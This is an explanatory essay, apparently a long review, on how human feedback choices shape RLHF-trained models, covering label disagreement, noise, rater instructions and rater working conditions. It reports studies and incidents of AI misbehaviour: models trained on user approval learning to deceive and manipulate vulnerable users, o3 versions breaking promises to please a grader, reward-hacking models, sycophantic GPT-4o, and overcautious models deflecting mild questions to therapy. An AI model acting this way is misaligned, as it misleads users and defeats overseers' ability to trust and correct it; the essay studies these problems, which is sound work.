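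Moving the bias into a rubric has a major advantage, because people can read the rubric. Anyone checking the social-harmony rubric before training could have objected to the line about avoiding corrections, whereas it took a statistical analysis of 15,000 labels to find a similar tendency in HH-RLHF. Omissions are harder to spot by reading, but developers can look for them by collecting some judgements without the rubric, as Mahmoud's team did. The Sparrow team found gaps in a similar way. When people tried to provoke any kind of harm, instead of a breach of one rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific harm rules covered.

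## Experiments that follow reviewers' choices into a trained model

Changing the instructions, the rubric or the voting rule changes the labels, but not necessarily the model. To test whether the model changes too, researchers vary only the feedback, train a model on each version and compare the results.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts concerned gender. A model without safety filters wrote the answers, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. After removing careless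 participants, the team had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, or about three per answer. Reviewers' ratings differed on about 85% of the answers.

The team then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of them versions built to refuse less than usual. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average fall in toxicity for each way of handling disagreement, and how many labels remain after each is applied.

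| Method | Labels left | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Pick one reviewer's rating at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | 0.039 |

The figure of 260 is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement. Ali and colleagues do not report how many training pairs each method produced. That number may differ from the number of labels, because two answers with equal ratings can't form a better-and-worse pair.

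They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting and consensus filtering throw away. The consensus result is weak support for this, because consensus filtering discards about 85% of the answers and would probably do badly even if the discarded ratings were no more informative than the rest. Keeping every rating also gives the model three times as many labels as majority voting does, which may explain some of its advantage.

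Averaging is the more informative comparison because it leaves one label per answer, as majority vote does. It reduced toxicity by almost 50% more than majority vote did. The number of labels can't explain the difference, though the number of pairs might.

But averaging also hides disagreement, so its success doesn't show that preserving disagreement helps. With only three reviewers and five options, there is often no majority. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, majority vote picks one of those ratings at random, while the average rounds to 3. This would explain why majority vote did barely better than picking a reviewer at random. Averaging may have helped by cancelling more of the random error, or by keeping a trace of strong dissent, since ratings of 2, 2 and 5 average to 3 but produce a majority for 2. Training on equal numbers of pairs, with more reviewers per answer, would help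 separate these explanations.

Using a coarser rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.225 when the team reduced the same ratings to three points and by 0.198 when they reduced them to two. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so it again had less data. The training algorithm mattered more. On a combined set of toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) lowered it by only 0.020. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same request.

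Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from different groups of people. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, about half the difference between averaging and majority vote. On emotional awareness, models trained on white participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher than those trained on conservatives'. But GPT-4o-mini produced these scores, so they measure emotional awareness only by its standard. Black participants rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did, and might well have scored the trained models differently. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers, too few to establish how well its scores match human judgment.

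### Random errors and consistent ones

Ali's team had no correct answers to check against, so they couldn't tell which of the conflicting ratings were mistakes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the scores of a large reward model as the truth. A much smaller model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and the reward model picked the better one in each pair. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of these labels and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers scored higher than those it gave before training.

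Moderate noise did fairly little damage. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why. If the better answer would otherwise always win, flipping 10% of the labels leaves a score gap of 2.2 in its favour, and flipping 30% leaves 0.85. Either gap is large enough for the model to learn which answer to prefer. But the gap falls to 0.41 at 40%, 0.20 at 45% and zero at 50%.

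For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one benchmark are wrong. Across most of that range, noise does relatively little harm. But some of the "wrong" labels presumably reflect differences of taste, which would not behave like random errors.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of label noise. They flipped labels at random, made errors more likely when two answers had similar scores, or added a random error to each score before comparing them. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. Training only on pairs with a clear winner helped with the second and third kinds, where most errors fall on close pairs, even when it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. Developers would find this remedy harder to apply, because the researchers used the true scores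 to decide which pairs were clear, and developers don't have those.

Rad and colleagues later found a similar threshold when they corrupted the grades for Python problems.

None of Gao's three kinds of noise is a bias. The third kind is meant to imitate a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly, but it gives every answer a fresh random error, while a real reward model makes the same mistake on similar answers. If a reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point too high, that error favors the agreeing answer each time it is compared with a correcting one.

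Suppose reviewers compare 1,000 pairs of responses and mislabel 5% of them. In 50 of the pairs, one response agrees with a user's false claim and the other corrects it. If the errors are random, they affect only two or three of those 50 pairs, and the model still learns to correct people. If reviewers instead choose agreement in all 50 and label everything else correctly, the error rate is still 5%, but the model learns to agree. Its overall win rate might hardly change, because the other 950 labels are correct, so an average score like the one Gao and colleagues used could miss the problem.

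Gaebler and colleagues' experiment with stereotyped labels supports this, because the models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias. A model can also pick up a bias that is not in the labels. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model trained with GRPO, in which the reward depended only on an answer's quality. A second trait, which did not affect the reward, became more common if the better answers tended to have it and less common if they tended to lack it. If no answer had the trait at the start, it could not spread. The experiment tracked these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads when it is correlated with reproductive success. The covariance result that explains how RLHF amplifies agreement has the same form.

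Some biases can be predicted before training starts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics that relies mainly on how common a behaviour already is and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The developers fitted the equation's one learning constant on a single run. Across 318 runs, its predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. So a developer could measure how a reward model scores agreement before using it and get a reasonable idea of what training would do. The forecasts cover only misbehaviours that a grader could detect.

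### Granting requests and refusing them

The task itself can also push a model consistently in one direction, even when reviewers do it well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave crowdworkers two tasks. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the rejected one. The HH-RLHF dataset contains these labels.

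A reward model trained mainly on one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other, so a model that learned only to recognize helpful answers tended to prefer harmful ones. A reward model trained on both sets could learn to recognize both helpful and harmless answers. But when the team overemphasized harmlessness in training, the chatbot answered even mildly sensitive questions by suggesting therapy or professional help.

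Bai and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The reviewers had marked the worse of two answers, which showed the model what to avoid but not how to reply well to a troubling request. The model could avoid nearly all such mistakes by flatly refusing. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an overlapping team added that crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For the new comparisons, the team told reviewers to choose the more thoughtful answer when two were equally harmless.

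Later work suggests that part of this conflict comes from treating the choice as all or nothing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that judges whether the answer is safe, instead of whether the request should be refused. If helpfulness and safety each run from 0 to 1 and the reward is their product, full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1, while a general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6. Training would then favor the general explanation. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5 and reports that it made answers both safer and more helpful, especially where the same information has good and bad uses. Models did the grading, as with the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues,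 so the result is only weak evidence about whether human reviewers with better instructions would have achieved the same.

The same model can refuse too many requests of one kind and comply with too many of another. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five leading models to write false medical advice that treated two names for the same drug as two different drugs. This resembles the poster example, since the request is friendly but its premise is wrong. The models complied in up to 100% of cases, even though they had the knowledge to spot the mistake. Further training on illogical requests made refusals much more common without lowering scores on general benchmarks.

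Chen and colleagues blame training models to be helpful. They may be right, but they tested finished models and did not vary the original feedback, so reviewers' choices are only one possible cause. When Gaebler and colleagues put more weight on fulfilling requests, their models became more harmful. This evidence is more direct, but they reweighted an AI grader's scores, not human reviewers' labels.

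### Training on users' approval

Reviewers with instructions can balance one aim against another, but users who click thumbs-up have no duty to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what a model learns if it trains directly on users' approval. They had other language models play the users because it would be unethical to try this on real people. The settings included therapy-like conversations, requests for advice, political questions and help with bookings.

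The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for a better rating. In the booking setting, for example, a model could earn approval by claiming that a failed booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it could earn approval by encouraging a harmful habit that the user wanted to continue.

More worryingly, even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Suppose a manipulative answer scores 1 point more than an honest one with the vulnerable 2% and 1 point less with everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, manipulation lowers its average score by 0.96 points, and training discourages it. But if the conversation reveals which users are vulnerable, the model can manipulate only them, gaining the extra point without losing any with the others.

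Such behaviour is also hard to find. A developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and will usually see no more than three. The average rating still looks good because everyone gets answers they like.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for manipulation: mixing in ordinary safety training, and using an AI grader to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leaving subtler manipulation than before. One would expect this if filtering removes only the manipulation that the grader detects.

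The researchers decided which simulated users would reward manipulation, so the study doesn't measure how many real users would, or how strongly. Real users may also notice a failed booking and come back to complain, which a rating at the end of a conversation doesn't capture. The experiment does show that a model can learn to exploit a weakness in a few people's feedback without anyone intending it. Averages over a whole dataset, including the small margins in favour of agreement found in public preference data, could hide such a problem.

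### Learning to please the judge as such

The models in these experiments learned particular habits that earned high scores. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what its judge rewards and doing that. It would behave well as long as the judge rewarded good behaviour, so ordinary tests could not distinguish it from a model whose goal was to do the task well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set stated the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding task, which the model could finish only by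 breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. If the two copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting their behavior.

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants would have been easier. But many of the planted beliefs are implausible, such as a leadership that insists on a certain style of loop in code, so a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In some cherry-picked examples, models did so and sided with users because they thought the test would reward it.

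The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
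| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its word 91% of the time. The early version broke its promise much less often under either belief than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any document about honesty makes a model somewhat more honest, so they rely on the difference between the two copies.

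The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. When the documents set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved, the effect changed little. This comparison serves as a control, because if later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, that effect should have grown too.

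Reward hacking seems to encourage the same tendency. The team also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results come from a few models, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training that a released model would get. The tendency may also depend heavily on context. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused ordinary harmful requests. It complied with them only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

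Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since proposed a mathematical framework to explain why traits spread during reinforcement learning. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they present it as a way to measure the training pressures behind a trait instead of arguing about them. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model, offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to learn one such trait, seeking reward.

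Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks of ten kinds. A trick that works on only one kind has about 100 chances to earn a reward, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, has 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick has only about 10 chances and reward-seeking still has 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant with enough variety, even if it is very rare at the start. The o3 results are consistent with this but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run, not runs with more and less variety.

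All of this concerns graders in general, mostly automated ones. Højmark and colleagues define a grader as the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and the promise experiment used a grader of this kind. The results therefore do not show that human reviewers taught o3 to please its judge, or that a model would try as hard to please a human judge. Reviewers disagree with each other and change their minds, which may make them harder for a model to predict than a program that checks code. But they judge responses to every kind of request, and a preference that many of them share, such as a preference for agreement, would lead them to reward the same strategy whatever the request.

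If a model learns to look for its judge's preferences, better labels might not fix the problem. Reviewers who consistently reward corrections would produce a model that corrects people when it predicts that such reviewers will judge it, but it might still flatter a user when it predicts that the user's thumbs-up will be the score. Højmark's method could test this directly. One copy of a model would be given documents in which human reviewers reward correction, and another would be given documents in which they reward agreement.

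## Reports from deployed systems and from reviewers at work

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up clicks. The new version flattered people and, according to the account OpenAI published a week later, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to curb the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

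### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

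Changes that look harmless separately can still do damage together. Suppose correcting a false claim scores 0.5 higher than agreeing with it, and each of three changes moves the gap 0.2 towards agreement. Any one change leaves correction 0.3 ahead, but all three together put agreement 0.1 ahead. In the idealised version of RLHF, with β, the weight on the score, set to 10, a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would agree 2% of the time after training with any one change, and 54% with all three.

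OpenAI thinks something like this happened, but it is much surer of some parts of the story than of others.

| Claim | How OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | As a fact |
| The update added a reward signal from users' clicks | As a fact |
| The changes tipped the balance in combination | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | A belief |
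| Users' clicks amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Thumbs-up clicks are a plausible cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because public datasets show a slight preference for agreement and models trained on simulated users' approval learned manipulation. But the episode does not prove that the clicks were responsible. OpenAI could settle this by repeating the training without the clicks and changing nothing else, but its account does not report such a run.

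The problem was probably older than the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that the company's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder's summary of the investigation adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored after the rollback, also had sycophancy problems. Earlier versions may still have learned from clicks in some other way, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days before the full account, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a routine part of training.

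Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up. This would be unusual, because users click thumbs-up on a single answer, while reward models normally learn from comparisons between two answers. Lambert suspects that the new reward was too easy to raise, and that reinforcement learning concentrated on it to the detriment of the other rewards. This is an informed guess based on a few sentences in OpenAI's account.

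Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, especially if that person is the user. Shapira and colleagues made the same conjecture. The GPT-4o update is consistent with it, but the model's sycophancy could also have come from its memory features or its new data.

### The testers who were overruled

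Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked expert testers to talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, and now calls this the wrong decision.

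Experts and users had reviewed the same model and reached different verdicts. The experts judged it against OpenAI's rules, while the users judged answers to their own requests. The users' verdict was numerical, but the experts reported only an impression. Lambert estimates that a company in this position has hundreds of measurements to look at before a release, and points out that researchers are used to trusting measurements over hunches.

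A larger trial would have helped little, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model. The trial also counted thumbs-up clicks, which the model had been trained to earn. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against testing a model with the same reviewers who trained it.

Accounts differ on how clearly the experts objected. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. As The Decoder summarises the Times's account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users came back more often. The two accounts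 may describe different groups of testers. If the Times is right, though, better expert reviewers would not have changed the outcome, because the existing ones had already identified the problem.

The sources also disagree about motive. Lambert, writing six months before the investigation, called the release an error in training and testing, and reported that the people who shape models' behaviour at leading labs were not thinking about user retention. The Times reports that return rates had become a key measure of success for ChatGPT. These reports could both be true. If managers choose between candidate versions by how often users return, they are in effect applying best-of-N selection to whole models, which can favour models that agree with users even if the trainers never think about retention.

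OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the trial numbers look good. In its shorter statement, it also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should catch some mistakes. For example, the parent with the science poster might click thumbs-up today and regret it once the teacher has seen the poster. Measuring long-term satisfaction won't catch mistakes that users never discover.

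### Instructions to reviewers

In December 2024, Google changed its written instructions for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, Google had previously told contractors to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths. It now told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note the gap in their knowledge. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

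Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. Someone who knows no chemistry can tell whether a chemistry answer is well organised, but the reply is reassuring only if Google separates judgements of style from judgements of accuracy and uses the notes.

Suppose 90% of people who know the physics choose the correction in the poster example, while everyone else judges by style and chooses the obliging answer 60% of the time. If only the people who know the physics rate the answers, the correction wins 90% of the time, a score gap of 2.2. If everyone rates them and 30% know the physics, the correction wins only 55% of the time, a gap of 0.20. If fewer than one in five know the physics, the obliging answer wins more often. Even if the ratings are used only for measurement, a company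 that relies on them to choose between models would be choosing partly on style.

Reviewers can also be confident and wrong. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a rater describes a model that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and calls the recommendation completely false. Yet a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology rated ginkgo extract as probably helpful for the condition. The rater may still have been right to worry, since such an answer could lead people to treat themselves instead of seeing a doctor. But it would take a specialist to tell whether the answer was false or only risky.

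In its 2023 guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, Google told raters in some cases to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and told them they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that one training example concerned the dose of a blood-pressure drug. More recently, Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, so they could finish in five minutes. If this is accurate, it is worse than a few reviewers quietly using chatbots. A rater who checks one Gemini answer against another will tend to approve whatever Gemini consistently gets wrong.

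xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly gave its reviewers political instructions. In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the reviewers, whom it calls "tutors", to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when training the chatbot Grok, according to Musk Watch. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, also citing Business Insider, reports that reviewers were told to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Musk has said that rival chatbots are politically biased and that xAI wants to focus on truth, "whether politically correct or not". On that view, the guidance corrects a bias that models already have. Whether or not it does, the political lean in the feedback comes from the company, and measuring how often reviewers agree with one another would not reveal it.

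In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, but there are too many other possible explanations to blame this guidance. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that days earlier xAI had changed the model's standing instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok had also learned from posts on X. Musk had asked users there for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on, and the replies included the claim that second-hand smoke isn't real.

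Musk attributed Grok's behaviour to its being "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That sounds like pressure toward compliance, but he gave no evidence that reviewers had rewarded it. xAI did not respond when PolitiFact, which published Czopek's article, asked what the company was doing about hate speech. The reviewers have changed since then, which makes it even harder to connect the guidance to Grok's behaviour. xAI dismissed a third of its annotation team and said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, The Decoder reports. By June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

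Reviewers may adopt a client's view even without such explicit guidance. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for machine learning. They found that the priorities of managers and clients strongly shaped how workers interpreted the images, and that workers mostly accepted the categories they were given as a normal part of the job. Reviewers who judge a chatbot's answers have more room for personal opinion than workers who label images, but the study is still a reason to doubt that averaging many reviewers' labels reveals what those people think.

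### What reviewers say about the work

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the most detailed recent survey of US reviewers. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, worked with TechEquity to survey 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interview 15 of them for about an hour each. Respondents worked for 28 vendors. Some rated search results, moderated content or wrote text instead of judging chatbots.

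Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The answers that bear most directly on the quality of labels are these:

| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The standards for staying in the job are completely clear | 14% |
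| Training was highly effective | 15% |
| Gets tasks without adequate training several times a week or more | 46% |
| Has to meet an average estimated time per task | 69% |
| Has been suspended at some point | 31% |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that more than half of the workers given estimated task times said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. They also report that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they are not trained for, but "regularly" is too strong, because the figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". The largest group said it happened at least once a month.

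The interviews show more clearly how these conditions could affect a label. A worker at Telus, another vendor, described having five minutes to check a video that could be three hours long, with no pay for extra time. A former worker at Outlier, which Scale AI runs, had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. On another Outlier project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed. A worker who hasn't succeeded after 110 minutes has a strong reason to report a borderline answer as misbehavior.

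The Outlier worker also described being marked down on business questions by people who knew less about business. Managers discouraged appeals and suggested submitting more good tasks to raise the average. Of the respondents who had been suspended, 88% were not paid while suspended. In the principal-agent model, the penalty for failing a check is a lost bonus, but these workers could lose their whole income, which gives them more reason to guess what the auditor wants.

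Some reviewers respond to time pressure in ways that don't damage the data. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the allotted time was too short. Skipping a task avoids a careless label, and someone with more time or knowledge may pick it up. Rules against skipping, like Google's, make it harder for reviewers to do this.

The union tested its questionnaire on its own members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to see it and answer. People who had already quit in frustration, or who feared breaking a confidentiality agreement, were probably less likely to. This self-selection is a bigger problem than the sample size. If 160 people had been drawn at random, a figure of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if Google alone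 uses as many as 12,000 such workers, as The Nation (2025) reports it may. That calculation doesn't apply to a self-selected sample.

Researchers in Europe reduced this problem by posting a short survey as a paid task on the platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it, according to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*. This method still misses people who have left, but it doesn't depend on a union's contacts. The survey covered working conditions and well-being, so it doesn't measure label quality either.

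A self-selected survey can establish that a practice exists, particularly when people at unconnected companies describe it independently. Such accounts show that some workers are not paid for work that runs over the time limit. Workers at Telus and Outlier described this in 2025, as did Victoria, the communications specialist whom bianet interviewed in 2026. Her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed three hours in total over her last two weeks.

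Victoria's project employed highly qualified people, so higher pay and credentials do not necessarily give reviewers more time. But conditions on expert platforms vary widely. Mint reports rates at Mercor of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and $150 for poets, and a company spokeswoman said many of its experts feel responsible for making models accurate. A consultant whom bianet calls Deniz had two fairly good years at the Russian company Yandex, with team leaders the workers trusted, until an email ended the project without notice. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and psychological harm. The complaints were serious enough for the company to pay to settle them, but the settlement doesn't establish that each one was true.

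### Whether working conditions change the labels

None of these reports includes the labels that the workers produced, and how reviewers feel about the job may not reflect how carefully they judge. McAleese and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's contractors provides some evidence that hurrying leads to errors, but nobody has run the same test with a five-minute limit and no pay for overruns.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on stress rather than hurry. They distinguish a change in the reviewer's condition, such as exhaustion or distress, from a change in the label. A change in condition matters for training only if it changes the label. If a share f of labels come from reviewers under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by f × δ. For example, if one label in five comes from a reviewer under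 strain and strain raises the chance by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points.

That would move an even split to 53/47, a score gap of 0.12. In the idealised version of RLHF, a model that starts by giving such answers 30% of the time would give them 33% of the time at β = 1 and 59% at β = 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and the 15 points for illustration, and nobody has measured either.

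Strain might affect preference labels in two ways. Reviewers could carry it over from other work, such as moderating violent content for the same vendor, or the requests they judge could themselves be distressing. There is some evidence that reviewers see such material. In the union's survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said their employer gave them no mental health support. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI asked its human data team to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". None of this shows that exposure affects how reviewers judge answers.

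Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict that strained reviewers will prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off any advice. They draw on psychological research into how people seek comfort under distress and how mood affects judgement. Their prediction is plausible, but so is the opposite, since a reviewer near the end of a bad shift might find lengthy sympathy tiresome and choose a brisker answer.

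Most of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's predictions concern the finished model, so outsiders can test them. If the hypothesis is right, models should be unusually validating when users write about grief, loneliness or crisis, and about as warm as usual on neutral questions. But deliberately training a model to comfort people in distress would produce much the same pattern. The two authors list deliberate design among the rival explanations, and they don't claim to know how any particular model was trained.

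The most direct prediction is that reviewers prefer unconditional validation more as they see more disturbing content. Testing it requires records of who labelled what and when, which companies rarely publish. Even then, reviewers who have seen more disturbing content may also have been given different tasks, so a company would learn more by assigning the content at random. Time limits would be easier and kinder to randomise. Half the reviewers could have five minutes for each pair of responses and half could have thirty, and the company could compare how often each group chooses correction over validation.

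An audit would also need reviewers from many workplaces. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each supply one label. If the labels are independent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, just small enough to detect a 3-point shift. But if the reviewers work in five groups of 200, sharing a vendor, schedule and rules might give the labels within each group a correlation of 0.1. By Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation, the 1,000 labels would then carry as much information as 48 independent ones, and the margin of error would rise to about 14 points. Hiring more reviewers at the same five workplaces would barely reduce it.
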